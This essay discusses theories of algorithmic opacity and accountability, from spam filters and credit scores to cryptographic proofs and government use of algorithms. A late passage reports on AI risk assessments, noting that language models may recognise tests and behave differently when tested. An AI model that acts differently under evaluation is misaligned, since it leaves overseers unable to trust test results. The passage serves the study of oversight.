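Burrell's programs show that someone can have all the code and weights, know how to read them, and still lack the kind of explanation that people give each other. A natural explanation can also be false. For example, it would be wrong to say that the filter blocked the email because it recognized a Nigerian scam.

They do not prove that experts cannot understand such systems, and the spam filter suggests that experts can. It is a linear model, like the five-weight loan score. The sample email in *Programming Exercise 6* contains 45 of the listed words, so anyone with the weights could check its score on paper in a few minutes and work out exactly how deleting any word would change it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes three types of transparency identified by the philosopher Kathleen Creel: knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the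 code carries it out, and how the program actually ran, including on what data. Anyone with the course files could have all three for the spam filter.

The filter contains no human-style reason for its weights. A reader can easily invent one for "our", since companies like to write about "our products" and "our offer". That explanation may be true, but nothing in the filter confirms it.

Selbst and Barocas adapt Burrell's classification and divide this last form into two problems. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are so "complex, numerous, and interdependent" that nobody can practically inspect them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can work out in their head how the model turns inputs into outputs. A model can be inscrutable in this sense even if an expert could eventually understand it. They call a model *nonintuitive* when people can follow its rules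 but can't sensibly explain why the patterns behind those rules should hold.

"The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" lists four properties that make a model easier for a person to simulate: equal changes in an input always have equal effects (linearity), the effect always goes in the same direction (monotonicity), there are no sudden jumps (continuity), and there are few variables (low dimensionality). The spam score is a simple sum, so it is hard to simulate only because it has 1,899 weights, too many to keep in mind. Anyone can still see what a particular word does to the score. The filter is therefore mainly nonintuitive, whereas the digit network is both inscrutable and nonintuitive.

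Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness need different remedies. People facing an inscrutable model need a usable description of its rules, while those facing a nonintuitive model already have the rules and need to know why the rules are what they are.

Selbst and Barocas give an example from consumer credit, a real scoring system that a law review article described in 1980. It awarded points for how long applicants had lived at their current address:

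| Time at address | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | back to 39 |

A loan officer could read this table to a customer in ten seconds. The customer would learn that she got 12 points fewer for having lived in the same flat for two years than she would have if she had just moved in. She would probably be more annoyed than before, because the table shows exactly how she was scored but doesn't explain why two years in the same flat should count against her.

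### How far intuition can be trusted

One response is to make every model simple enough for experts to check against what they already know, which sometimes works very well. Selbst and Barocas describe a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications, which had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The hospital records did show this pattern, because patients with asthma came in earlier and got more attention in the hospital. A hospital that treated them as low-risk would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers caught the problem because they could see the rule and knew something about asthma.

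But suppose the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk instead. A doctor would have no obvious explanation for why that is right or wrong. It could be a quirk of the records or a discovery. Selbst and Barocas argue that machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns nobody would have thought of, and that intuition is least useful for judging these patterns.

People also invent explanations too easily. In another well-known case, researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. The reason seems obvious, since wolves are more likely to be photographed in snow. But Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had the snow, until they looked it up. Apparently, they would have found an explanation for huskies in snow just as convincing.

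This seems like a serious problem for any rule that allows only features with an intuitive link to the outcome. Such a rule excludes real patterns that nobody can explain and keeps false ones that sound plausible. The opposite rule, which excludes only what is obviously wrong, would have caught the asthma error but might miss a subtler one.

Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document how they built a model, including what they tried and rejected and what constraints they worked under. This can help with questions that the weights alone can't answer, such as why "Nigeria" counts for almost nothing in the spam filter. The reason is probably not that the word was rare in training, because according to the handout, a word had to occur at least 100 times in the email collection to make the list. Perhaps most of the emails that mention Nigeria also mention money, in which case the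 filter can already catch the spam among them using its other weights. Someone would need the training emails to check this.

How much of this applies to lending depends on the model. Selbst and Barocas note that credit models mostly use features that experts have chosen, such as length of employment, so they usually avoid the digit network's problem of features without names. A large network can still combine ordinary features in ways that have no name. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, replies that the people who build the system choose this kind of complexity.

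### Opacity that nobody could remove

Other writers make stronger claims than Burrell. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI governance, calls the opacity of modern machine learning "structural and enduring". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity *in practice*, where a model has too many parts for anyone to check, from opacity *in principle*. It says machine learning will often be opaque in principle, because the system sets part of its own program and people may not know which parts came from them and which from the data. The spam filter is an exception, because people chose the rules for the word list and training determined the weights.

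Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is *shallow* when the system's owner could end it. It is *standard* when even the experts don't know how the system works, as with many neural networks. It is *deep* when the experts could not know, however hard they tried.

Müller's argument for deep opacity starts from questions that data protection law requires organisations to answer, such as whether a data set is anonymous and what information someone could derive from it. An expert can establish what a given method reveals about a given data set. But nobody knows what methods people will invent later or what other data they will combine with the data set, and researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in data released as anonymous. Müller concludes that even an expert with perfect knowledge of the present could not justify an answer.

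Burrell asks how a system got from its input to its output, whereas Müller asks about everything that anyone might ever infer from the data. By his standard, even the five-weight loan score would be deeply opaque, because it too uses credit records that someone could later combine with other information. His concept applies equally to a table of five numbers and a huge neural network, so it can't be a stronger version of the problem with the network. Future methods of analysis also don't affect why the applicant scored 392, because that calculation has already happened.

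His argument applies better to consent. When a borrower lets a bank use her spending records, nobody can tell her everything those records might one day reveal, so her consent cannot be fully informed.

Even there, the word "cannot" is too strong, as Müller's own discussion of *differential privacy* shows. This is a family of methods that add random noise to data in order to limit what anyone can learn about an individual. Suppose a lender wants to know how many of its customers have ever hidden a debt. Each customer secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has hidden a debt then says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability ¼. If *p* is the true share of customers who have hidden a debt, the share who say "yes" will be about

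½*p* + ¼

If 40% say "yes", the lender can work out that *p* is about 30%. But it learns much less about any one person. A "yes" triples the odds that she has hidden a debt, which here raises the probability from 30% to 56%. No future method can extract more from her answer, because nobody recorded the coin tosses. Müller writes that "we cannot know" how much information a data set contains, but here the lender can calculate in advance a limit that holds for every method.

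The technique has a drawback for lending, since a bank can't sensibly refuse someone a loan over an answer that may have come from a coin toss. A system that makes decisions about individuals usually needs accurate records of them. Müller says that avoiding deep opacity would take massive changes, in particular giving up identifiable data altogether, but calls this "not impossible". If that is right, deep opacity results partly from choices about what data to collect, and people could choose differently.

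### What Burrell recommends

Depending on the application, Burrell recommends some combination of audits, more transparent alternatives such as open-source software, education for the public and for programmers, and avoiding machine learning in some critical uses. She does not conclude that people have lost control of these systems.

Audits are promising because they don't require anyone to read the model. Burrell's experiment with the scam email was a small audit. She changed the wording, watched the output, and found a weakness that the list of top words would not have revealed, since it doesn't show which combinations of words decide a particular case. A regulator could test a credit model similarly by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one or two details.

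Avoiding machine learning is the only one of Burrell's measures that eliminates the mismatch, but it may reduce accuracy. That would not be worthwhile for spam, since the filter makes only about 15 mistakes in 1,000 and people can check the junk folder for an email they expect. The case for a simpler model is much stronger for credit decisions because, as Pasquale pointed out, wrongful refusals usually go unnoticed.

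## Kroll: no system is beyond understanding

Someone who has no idea why Burrell's spam filter gives the word "our" the largest weight can still count the emails it gets wrong. Kroll regards such a count as a form of understanding, and thinks people who call software inscrutable overlook it because they focus too much on its inner workings.

Kroll starts from the fact that people build and buy software for a purpose. In the loan example, somebody at the bank wanted fewer defaults or quicker decisions, and decided that the vendor's model was good enough to use on customers. That person presumably had a reason, such as a trial on past loans. A regulator can demand that reason and judge whether it was sound, without knowing what each weight in the model does.

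This is why Kroll calls inscrutability a "category error", the mistake of attributing a property to the wrong kind of thing. When the bank says that nobody can understand the model, it turns a question about its own conduct (why did it think this model was fit to use?) into a question about mathematics. This protects the bank, since nobody can blame it for failing to do the impossible. Kroll writes that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures.

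Kroll gives the example of online advertising. It is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advert at a particular moment. But advertising companies spend heavily on these systems because they measure clicks and revenue, so they evidently understand the systems well enough for their own purposes. If they cannot explain a single advert, Kroll says, that is because of how they chose to design the system.

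Kroll's argument is weakest where it moves from the fact that someone made a decision to the claim that they had good reasons for it. A manager may buy a model because rival banks have it, and knowing this doesn't help anyone understand what the model does to applicants. Kroll accepts that organisations often build systems irresponsibly, by running a learning program over some data without considering what the results should capture. Understanding such a system may take careful experiments or new data. His thesis that systems "can and must be understood" is therefore partly a demand, and his argument gives better support to the claim that they must be understood than to the claim that they can be.

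### Complexity as a choice

Kroll answers Burrell in a footnote, saying that complexity is also a choice and that many complex systems, such as those in aviation, still "make robust guarantees of safety or performance".

Engineers in such fields begin by writing down *invariants*, properties that must hold whatever happens. For example, when a pilot moves a control, the matching surface on the plane must always respond in a certain way. To ensure this, engineers might require several motors to drive the surface, so that the others can move it if one fails. An inspector can check that this requirement is met without following every calculation on the plane.

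The bank could also set invariants, such as requiring that the same file always gets the same score and that a higher income never lowers a score if everything else stays the same. The five-weight table meets both conditions, since each extra thousand pounds adds two points. The vendor could also build a neural network that always meets them. The bank could then guarantee both conditions for every applicant, even if nobody could explain why one of them scored 392.

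However, these guarantees cover only a small part of what the model does. Aircraft engineers can specify in advance how a control surface should respond to each movement of the control, but nobody can specify which borrowers will repay, which is why the bank uses machine learning. Kroll admits that the question of how to test learned models from the inside is "far from settled".

In his reply, Kroll also answers a different question from Burrell's. She asks whether an expert can follow how a model reaches its outputs, and he points out that somebody chose a model nobody can follow, so both can be right. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) had stated that machine learning sometimes produces rules "in ways that no human can explain". A year later, Kroll wrote that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. If "explain" means giving reasons that a person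 would recognise, he does not show that this is true, but most of his argument does not depend on it.

Kroll needs a standard for operators who choose badly. Some legal scholars compare the harm from automated decisions to pollution, a side effect that nobody quite intended. He prefers a comparison with medicine. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but the law still punishes those who fall below a standard of care. Kroll wants people to call it "malpractice" when an operator deploys inadequate technology.

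A mistake alone would not be malpractice, since the bank might have tested the model thoroughly on people like its own customers and still been unlucky enough to refuse a good borrower. It would be guilty of malpractice if it had never tested the model and a test would have revealed the problem. Kroll also calls it malpractice when an operator cannot reproduce an output that it should be able to reproduce, because computers are deterministic and engineers can record any random numbers a program uses. Cases between thorough testing and none are harder to judge. Kroll concedes that the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored", which would leave a court with little guidance.

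### What a reviewer would ask the bank for

Kroll borrows two terms from logic. An intensional definition gives a rule, such as "the even numbers between 1 and 9", and an extensional definition lists the members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding of a system means knowing its goals, its requirements and why its designers built it as they did. Extensional understanding comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people.

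A reviewer who wanted both kinds of understanding of the loan model might ask for the following. The findings are made up.

| Kind | Request | What the reviewer might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensional | The requirements the bank gave the vendor | The vendor trained the model to predict any late payment, but the bank cares about loans that people never repay |
| Intensional | The alternatives, and why the bank rejected them | Nobody compared the model with a five-weight table |
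| Intensional | The tests the vendor ran, and their results | The test data included hardly any tenants |
| Extensional | The applicant's file, and a fresh run of the model on it | The score is 392 again, but one missed payment belongs to somebody else |
| Extensional | Scores for pairs of applications that differ in one detail | A change of postcode costs 20 points |
| Extensional | Repayment records for approved loans | More borrowers default than the vendor predicted |

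The bank could use this material to write an *assurance case*, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. Safety engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones and give evidence for each. The bank's main claim might be that the score is fit for deciding car loans of up to £10,000. To support it, the bank might claim that 90% of borrowers who score between 400 and 420 repay, and cite the vendor's records of past loans.

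This assumes that the bank's customers resemble the people in those records. Perhaps the vendor's borrowers applied in person at a branch, while the bank's apply on their phones. The claim could then be false even if the evidence is accurate.

Repayment records would test the assumption. Suppose 500 borrowers in this band take out loans and 80 of them default, when the bank had expected 50. If the true default rate were 10%, the standard deviation would be √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7, so chance would rarely move the number by more than about 13. With an excess of 30, the reviewer can tell that the forecast is wrong without inspecting the model's weights. It may have been wrong from the start, or the world may have changed since the vendor collected its data, which Kroll calls *concept drift*.

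A reviewer may not be able to ignore the mechanism altogether. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers, because people with good clothes tend to have higher incomes. He would reject the model even if the correlation were strong, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and a borrower could buy a suit. But a reviewer can only raise this objection if they know the model relies on clothing, which is easy to find out if "quality of clothing" is a listed feature but would be much harder if a network had inferred something similar from a borrower's purchases.

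The extensional half of the table also matters because outsiders often cannot get the information in the other half. Kroll says that records of the design process almost always exist but generally do not reach the people who need them for a review.

### Why an explanation or the code is not enough

Kroll does not think a right to an explanation of each decision would remedy opacity, because wrong outputs can also come with plausible explanations. People already tend to believe a machine's answers (automation bias), so a plausible explanation may make them even more likely to accept a wrong answer. Researchers have since tested this concern in experiments.

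Explaining decisions one at a time also hides patterns that appear only across many of them. In the bank's trial, the model would have wrongly refused 40 good borrowers in group A and 120 in group B. Even if the bank sent each of the 160 an accurate list of the points they had lost, no letter would reveal the gap between the groups. Kroll prefers explanations of the decisions people made during the design, such as why the bank accepted that gap.

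For an individual applicant, this seems too dismissive. If the bank tells her that she lost 80 points for two missed payments, and she missed only one, she will spot the error immediately. A reviewer with thousands of files probably would not. Kroll partly allows for this, because his category of extensional review includes laws that let people review a decision and correct errors in it.

Another common demand is for operators to publish their source code. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is neither sufficient nor necessary. A machine learning system's code describes how the model is trained, but the rule that scored an applicant is in the weights. Experts often struggle to predict what even an ordinary program will do by reading its code. If the vendor updates the model weekly, the published version may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

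The applicant also has no way to tell whether the published code produced her score. Many polling places in the United States have run updated voting software instead of the version the authorities had certified.

An operator does not need to publish its code if it can prove the facts that matter while keeping the code secret. Cryptographers have known how to do this for decades.

### A lottery that outsiders can check

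Kroll and colleagues use the diversity visa lottery as an example. Through this lottery, the US State Department grants permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. The department sorts applicants into six regional groups, puts each group in random order, and takes people from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people. Winners may face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. The lottery for the 2012 fiscal year initially produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

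Publishing everything would not solve this. The program apparently takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would produce different winners. Applicants also do not want the public to know that they applied.

Under the proposed solution, the department fixes the rule in advance, draws a random number that it cannot control, and proves that it followed the rule. A much smaller lottery, with made-up numbers, shows how this can work. An immigration office has two visas and five applicants. It chooses a secret number, 38. Each applicant writes a number from 00 to 99 on the form. After applications close, someone rolls dice in public and gets 19. For each applicant, the office adds 38, 19 and the applicant's number, then keeps the last two digits of the sum. The two applicants with the lowest results win the visas.

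| Applicant | Own number | Office's secret number | Dice | Draw number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 71 | 38 | 19 | 28 |
| Ben | 05 | 38 | 19 | 62 |
| Carla | 50 | 38 | 19 | 07 |
| David | 33 | 38 | 19 | 90 |
| Emeka | 96 | 38 | 19 | 53 |

Carla and Ana win. The office could not have arranged this by itself, because it chose 38 before anyone rolled the dice. But outsiders have to be sure that it chose 38 in advance and used it for everyone.

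For the first part, the office publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, before applications open. Nobody can see what is inside, and the office cannot change it. One way to seal a number *x* is to publish

*C* = *g*^*x* × *h*^*r*

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, *r* is a random number that the office keeps as its key, and the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a very large prime. Since *r* could be anything, *C* reveals nothing about *x*. To open the envelope, the office reveals *x* and *r*, and anyone can check that they produce *C*. The office could cheat only by finding a different *x* and *r* that produce the same *C*, and with large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to do that.

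These envelopes have another useful property. If someone multiplies two of them, the exponents add up:

*C*₁ × *C*₂ = *g*^(*x*₁ + *x*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

The result is an envelope containing the sum of the two numbers, and anyone can make it without opening the originals. Dividing one envelope by another gives the difference in the same way.

The office also seals each applicant's own number and draw number. To check Carla's result, an outsider combines the envelope for 38 with the one for her own number, adds the public 19, and subtracts the envelope for her draw number. The office then opens only this combined envelope. If the office followed the rule, the envelope contains 38 + 50 + 19 − 7 = 100, which counts as 0 because the toy lottery keeps only the last two digits. (Real schemes do the same with far longer numbers.) If the office had secretly used 40 instead of 38 for Carla, her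 draw number would have been 09 and the envelope would contain 98.

This is a simple *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The combined envelope contains 0 for every applicant the office treated correctly, so opening it reveals nothing about 38 or Carla. Every check uses the same published envelope for 38, so if all five succeed, the office must have used one number for everyone. A longer proof of the same kind can show that the two winners have the lowest draw numbers.

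In the general version by Kroll and colleagues, the operator seals a whole decision policy, the facts about a person, and the decision. It then proves that the sealed policy, applied to the sealed facts, gives the sealed decision. They call the resulting guarantee *procedural regularity*, which means that the operator chose the rule before knowing whom it would affect and applied the same rule to everyone. If somebody sues, a court can order the operator to reveal what it sealed.

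The bank could do this with the vendor's formula. The applicant would then know that her 392 came from the same formula as everyone else's score and that the loan officer had not lowered it out of dislike for her. The bank could also prove that her score would have been the same if she had been a man.

The method is now starting to work for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to a language model and then prove that a given response came from it. This would reveal whether somebody had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which few companies would accept for every response, but a proof about a formula with five weights would take far less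 computation.

### What the proof leaves open

The lottery proof would succeed even if the rule were terrible. Suppose the bank's formula deducts 100 points from anyone who lives in a certain district. The bank can seal this formula, apply it to everyone and pass every check. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that verified software may follow a specification that is unlawful or socially unacceptable.

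The proof's value also depends on whether the information in the envelopes is accurate. The State Department could invent applicants and give their places to its friends, and showing that it hasn't requires extra techniques borrowed from secure voting. Similarly, the bank can prove that 392 is the correct score for the applicant's file even if the file contains somebody else's missed payment.

Proofs about discrimination have a similar gap. A bank can prove that its formula ignores gender, but other features, such as time in the current job, may partly stand in for gender. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. This seems right, and Kroll and colleagues had conceded part of it by leaving policymakers to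 decide what counts as fair. They had also ranked external tests as the least powerful way to evaluate software, but in 2018 Kroll gave such tests a much larger role and cited the audit of the COMPAS reoffending score as one that found a real problem.

He also wanted designers to build in audit trails and records of where data came from. In 2021 he developed this into a principle he called traceability, which says that records should show how and why people built a system, as well as what it did, so that someone can connect its behaviour to the decisions behind it. For the missed payment wrongly linked to the applicant, the records might show which credit agency supplied it and who at the vendor had decided that a matching name was enough to make the link. Such records would help to meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires a person who understood the system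 and their responsibility for it. They would not be enough, because people can sign off on things they do not understand.

### How far Kroll and Pasquale disagree

Kroll agrees with most of what Pasquale says about power. He thinks opacity always results from the relationship between those who control a system and those it affects. A system can remain opaque, in his view, even when all the necessary data are available, if the authorities fail to act on them.

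Kroll cites Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* as an example of the demand for more transparency of code and data, and objects that transparency alone does not provide understanding. But Pasquale agrees, since he treats disclosure as only a step towards intelligibility.

Kroll and Pasquale differ more over secrecy. Kroll and colleagues accept that a tax authority should hide the signs of fraud it looks for, and that lenders have a legitimate interest in protecting their formulas. Cryptographic proofs let both keep these secrets and still answer for part of their conduct. Pasquale is much more suspicious of claims to secrecy, especially from companies. He could object that a bank might prove for years that it applies a secret rule consistently before anyone finds out that the rule is unfair.

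Kroll's other demands would answer this objection if a regulator could see the requirements, the rejected alternatives and the repayment records. But the regulator would need the legal power to obtain them, because banks have little reason to volunteer documents that might show malpractice. Pasquale's account is more useful here than Kroll's because it concerns the laws that decide who can see such information.

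### Models without a specific purpose

Kroll wrote before companies began to sell language models that can draft a court ruling, write software or discuss a medical test. A developer cannot list all the purposes of such a model, so it is not obvious what it would mean to judge the model fit for purpose.

The solution is often to ask whoever deploys the model. Nevada's employment department, for example, chose a language model for the specific purpose of drafting rulings on unemployment benefits. The department can test the model on past hearings and publish the results. Kroll's argument works about as well here as it does for a credit score.

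It works less well for the developer, who has to decide whether to release or use a model before anyone knows everything people will do with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of the reasons a developer can offer. Its section on misalignment (the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) closely resembles an assurance case. It sets out eight main claims, including that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and then discusses limitations.

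METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, acted as the sceptical expert. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

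The review supports Kroll in one respect, because outsiders could examine Anthropic's reasons and find weaknesses in them without following the models' internal calculations. However, the check was fairly light. It relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,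 saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

Pasquale would recognise these redactions as secrecy. But much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. Their uncertainty is harder for Kroll to explain, because they included the people with the most access and the strongest reasons to understand the situation.

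Language models also pose a problem for extensional understanding that credit scores do not. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help much.

Kroll could reply that a company should not deploy a model it cannot vouch for. But to call a deployment malpractice, he needs an accepted standard of good practice. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks no such standard exists yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra wants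 investigators to produce and publish far more evidence first.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, an exact specification lets people trust a result without following how anyone reached it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's library of mathematics). At one line per second, reading it without a break would take more than six months. The two communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November,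 after several independent checks.

They could do this because the hypothesis is an exact statement, namely that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a particular line. A mathematician can read the Lean version of this statement, which is far shorter than the proof, and confirm that it matches the original. The checker then confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it or whether anybody finds it intuitive.

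Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes a credit score correct. "A higher income never lowers the score" is exact, and a vendor could prove it for every possible applicant. "At least 90% of borrowers who score 400 will repay" is also exact, but it concerns the future, so the bank can only gather evidence for it. "The score is fair" has several exact versions, and they can conflict. The same score can predict the same repayment rate in two groups and still lead the bank to refuse a much larger share of the good borrowers in one of them. Kroll acknowledges that when values conflict, choosing which to build into the requirements is political.

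In this respect a credit model is more like a scientific simulation than a proof. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that physicists used some simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. A physicist can often compare a simulation's results with an experiment, but a bank can compare a credit model's predictions with actual outcomes only for the people it lends to.

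## Danaher and others: widespread opaque systems take decisions away from the public

Kroll would be satisfied if experts could show that a model was fit for its purpose, even if nobody else could understand it. That may be enough for a bank, whose customers can switch to another, but taxpayers can't choose their tax office. Danaher thinks that when the state forces decisions on people, it owes them more than an assurance that the decisions are good.

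Danaher calls government that runs on decision software *algocracy*, a term he adapts from the sociologist A. Aneesh. Prices structure what people do in a market, and laws and regulations structure what they do in a bureaucracy. In an algocracy, computer programs provide the structure by collecting and sorting the information that officials act on. Danaher uses the word neutrally, without implying that machines have seized power, and all the officials may remain in their jobs.

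Danaher distinguishes the opacity of automated systems from governments' secret collection of data, which many people object to. Citizens could agree to hand over all their data and still be unable to follow what the state did with it.

### Better results at a price

A procedure needs legitimacy to exercise authority over people rightfully. Some philosophers judge procedures only by their results, and others only by how they treat people. Danaher thinks both matter. Otherwise, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, or keep convicting the wrong people as long as it listened respectfully to everyone.

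His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Legitimate public decisions require that people can take part in the procedure and comprehend it.
2. Public bodies adopt algorithmic systems because these are faster and more accurate than officials working alone.
3. People cannot follow how some of these systems work, so relying on them more leaves less room for participation and comprehension.
4. Public bodies therefore pay for better results with some of their legitimacy.

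Danaher makes the point about better results in the text but leaves it out of the numbered version of his argument. That point makes the problem hard, because if the systems were worse than officials, governments could drop them and lose nothing.

Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. If political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund replies that rulers must justify their decisions with reasons that other people can understand, which the wise may be unable to do. Danaher thinks software is even less likely to meet this requirement.

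Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. Human storekeepers group similar items together, but Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space and records the location, so a kettle may sit next to a novel. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space, but a worker can find the kettle only by following the program's directions. He fears that public administration could end up like this through a series of steps that each seem sensible.

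Danaher says citizens need to be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, though not every detail. He thinks it is not enough to tell them that the system picks out likely tax evaders. The five-weight loan table would pass this test. It is less clear what he should say about a neural network whose operator publishes the inputs, the design records and the error rates for each group. Kroll would say that citizens could then criticise most of what matters. Danaher would probably answer that they still couldn't see how the factors led to a decision. The first premise is much easier to accept on Kroll's reading of "comprehend", but it then rules out far fewer systems.

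Danaher gives three reasons why governments will struggle to build systems that people can follow. Two are familiar from Pasquale and Burrell: laws protect secrets, and machine learning produces rules that are hard to interpret. He adds that different teams write new programs on top of older ones, and the output depends on how they all interact. An expert might understand each program in a benefits office and still have trouble working out why the office stopped somebody's payments.

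*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that many decision systems use fairly readable models, such as decision trees, and that researchers have promising ways to explain particular outputs of complex ones. This means that the threat varies a lot from one agency to the next, but it doesn't refute a prediction about where growing reliance on algorithms will lead.

### Why Danaher sees no easy way out

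One response is to resist such systems, and Danaher cites the writer Evgeny Morozov, who urges people to sabotage them in defence of democracy. Danaher doubts this would work, because devices that collect data are now so common that people stop noticing them. He also doubts it would be right, because an understaffed tax agency that gave up its software would miss evasion, and public services would lose the money.

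Resistance to automation might even make procedures less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and suggests that some of the majority's unease comes from losing officials who were biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build their own prejudices into a system, but he thinks careful designers could reduce the bias.

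The alternative is to keep the systems and find a way for people to stay involved. Human review is the obvious way, but a reviewer can't follow a system that nobody understands. A law could instead allow only interpretable systems. Danaher expects this to reduce accuracy somewhat and to meet opposition from the companies and agencies that benefit from opaque systems, especially once those systems are in place. Even if the law passed, ordinary citizens and judges would need experts to explain what the systems were doing, and would rarely have the confidence to challenge those experts. The result would be epistocracy, or rule by experts, instead of rule by algorithm.

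Danaher then considers enhancing citizens' minds. In 2013 he had proposed that drugs or brain implants could make public decisions more legitimate by helping people process more information. Here he argues that enhancing everyone to the level of the cleverest humans would weaken the experts' advantage, but would not help with systems that the cleverest humans cannot follow.

Others want citizens to film and record the authorities. This would give citizens more data about officials, but it would not help them understand the software.

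Finally, people could use their own programs to interpret the state's programs. This looked more speculative in 2016, before anyone could ask a language model about a letter from the tax office. Danaher objects that most people would depend on whoever built their assistant. He also notes that on the human-computer teams that played the best chess at the time, a top-ranked human player could be a handicap because such players overruled the computer too readily. Citizens with good assistants might likewise do best by deferring to them, but then they would take part in public decisions only in name.

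The remaining option is to combine a law restricting governments to systems that the best experts can understand with enhancement that brings everyone else up to the experts' level. Danaher is pessimistic because nobody has the technology for such enhancement.

But no large state has ever met this standard. Danaher acknowledges that citizens already defer to experts. He answers that this is a compromise we should improve on if we can, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. His answer is fair, but it makes legitimacy a matter of degree, so it matters how much less people understand about automated government than they did about government by officials.

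### Compared with real governments

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) argues that the public may not lose much when opaque systems take decisions away from it. A single vote rarely changes the outcome and studying policy takes time, so most voters sensibly remain ignorant of it. When some cities gave residents mapping software so they could help plan their neighbourhoods, participation did not increase.

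Officials' explanations are also less informative than they seem. Chomanski cites a review of research on judges' decisions, which found that the reasons judges gave did not reliably indicate what influenced them. In one study, judges who set bail named a complex set of considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

Chomanski then imagines a queen who tries criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has unexpectedly lost. She begins to consult a sage, who tells her whether the defendant is guilty and how confident the sage is, but never why. Independent auditors find that the queen is now more accurate, and that she would be more accurate still if she deferred to the sage whenever they disagreed. Chomanski thinks her subjects should welcome both the consultation and the deference, just as they would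 if she had gained the same accuracy through years of experience that she couldn't put into words.

The story depends heavily on the auditors. They somehow know who is guilty, and Chomanski stipulates that they are trustworthy. Real courts have no independent way to know who is guilty, and a government can check predictions of reoffending only against what released defendants go on to do.

An opaque decision also differs from one that voters simply don't know about. Most people never read a planning decision, but a journalist or an opposition politician can read it for them. Nobody can do this for a decision that nobody can follow. Although a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, an appeal court can still examine whether they justify the sentence.

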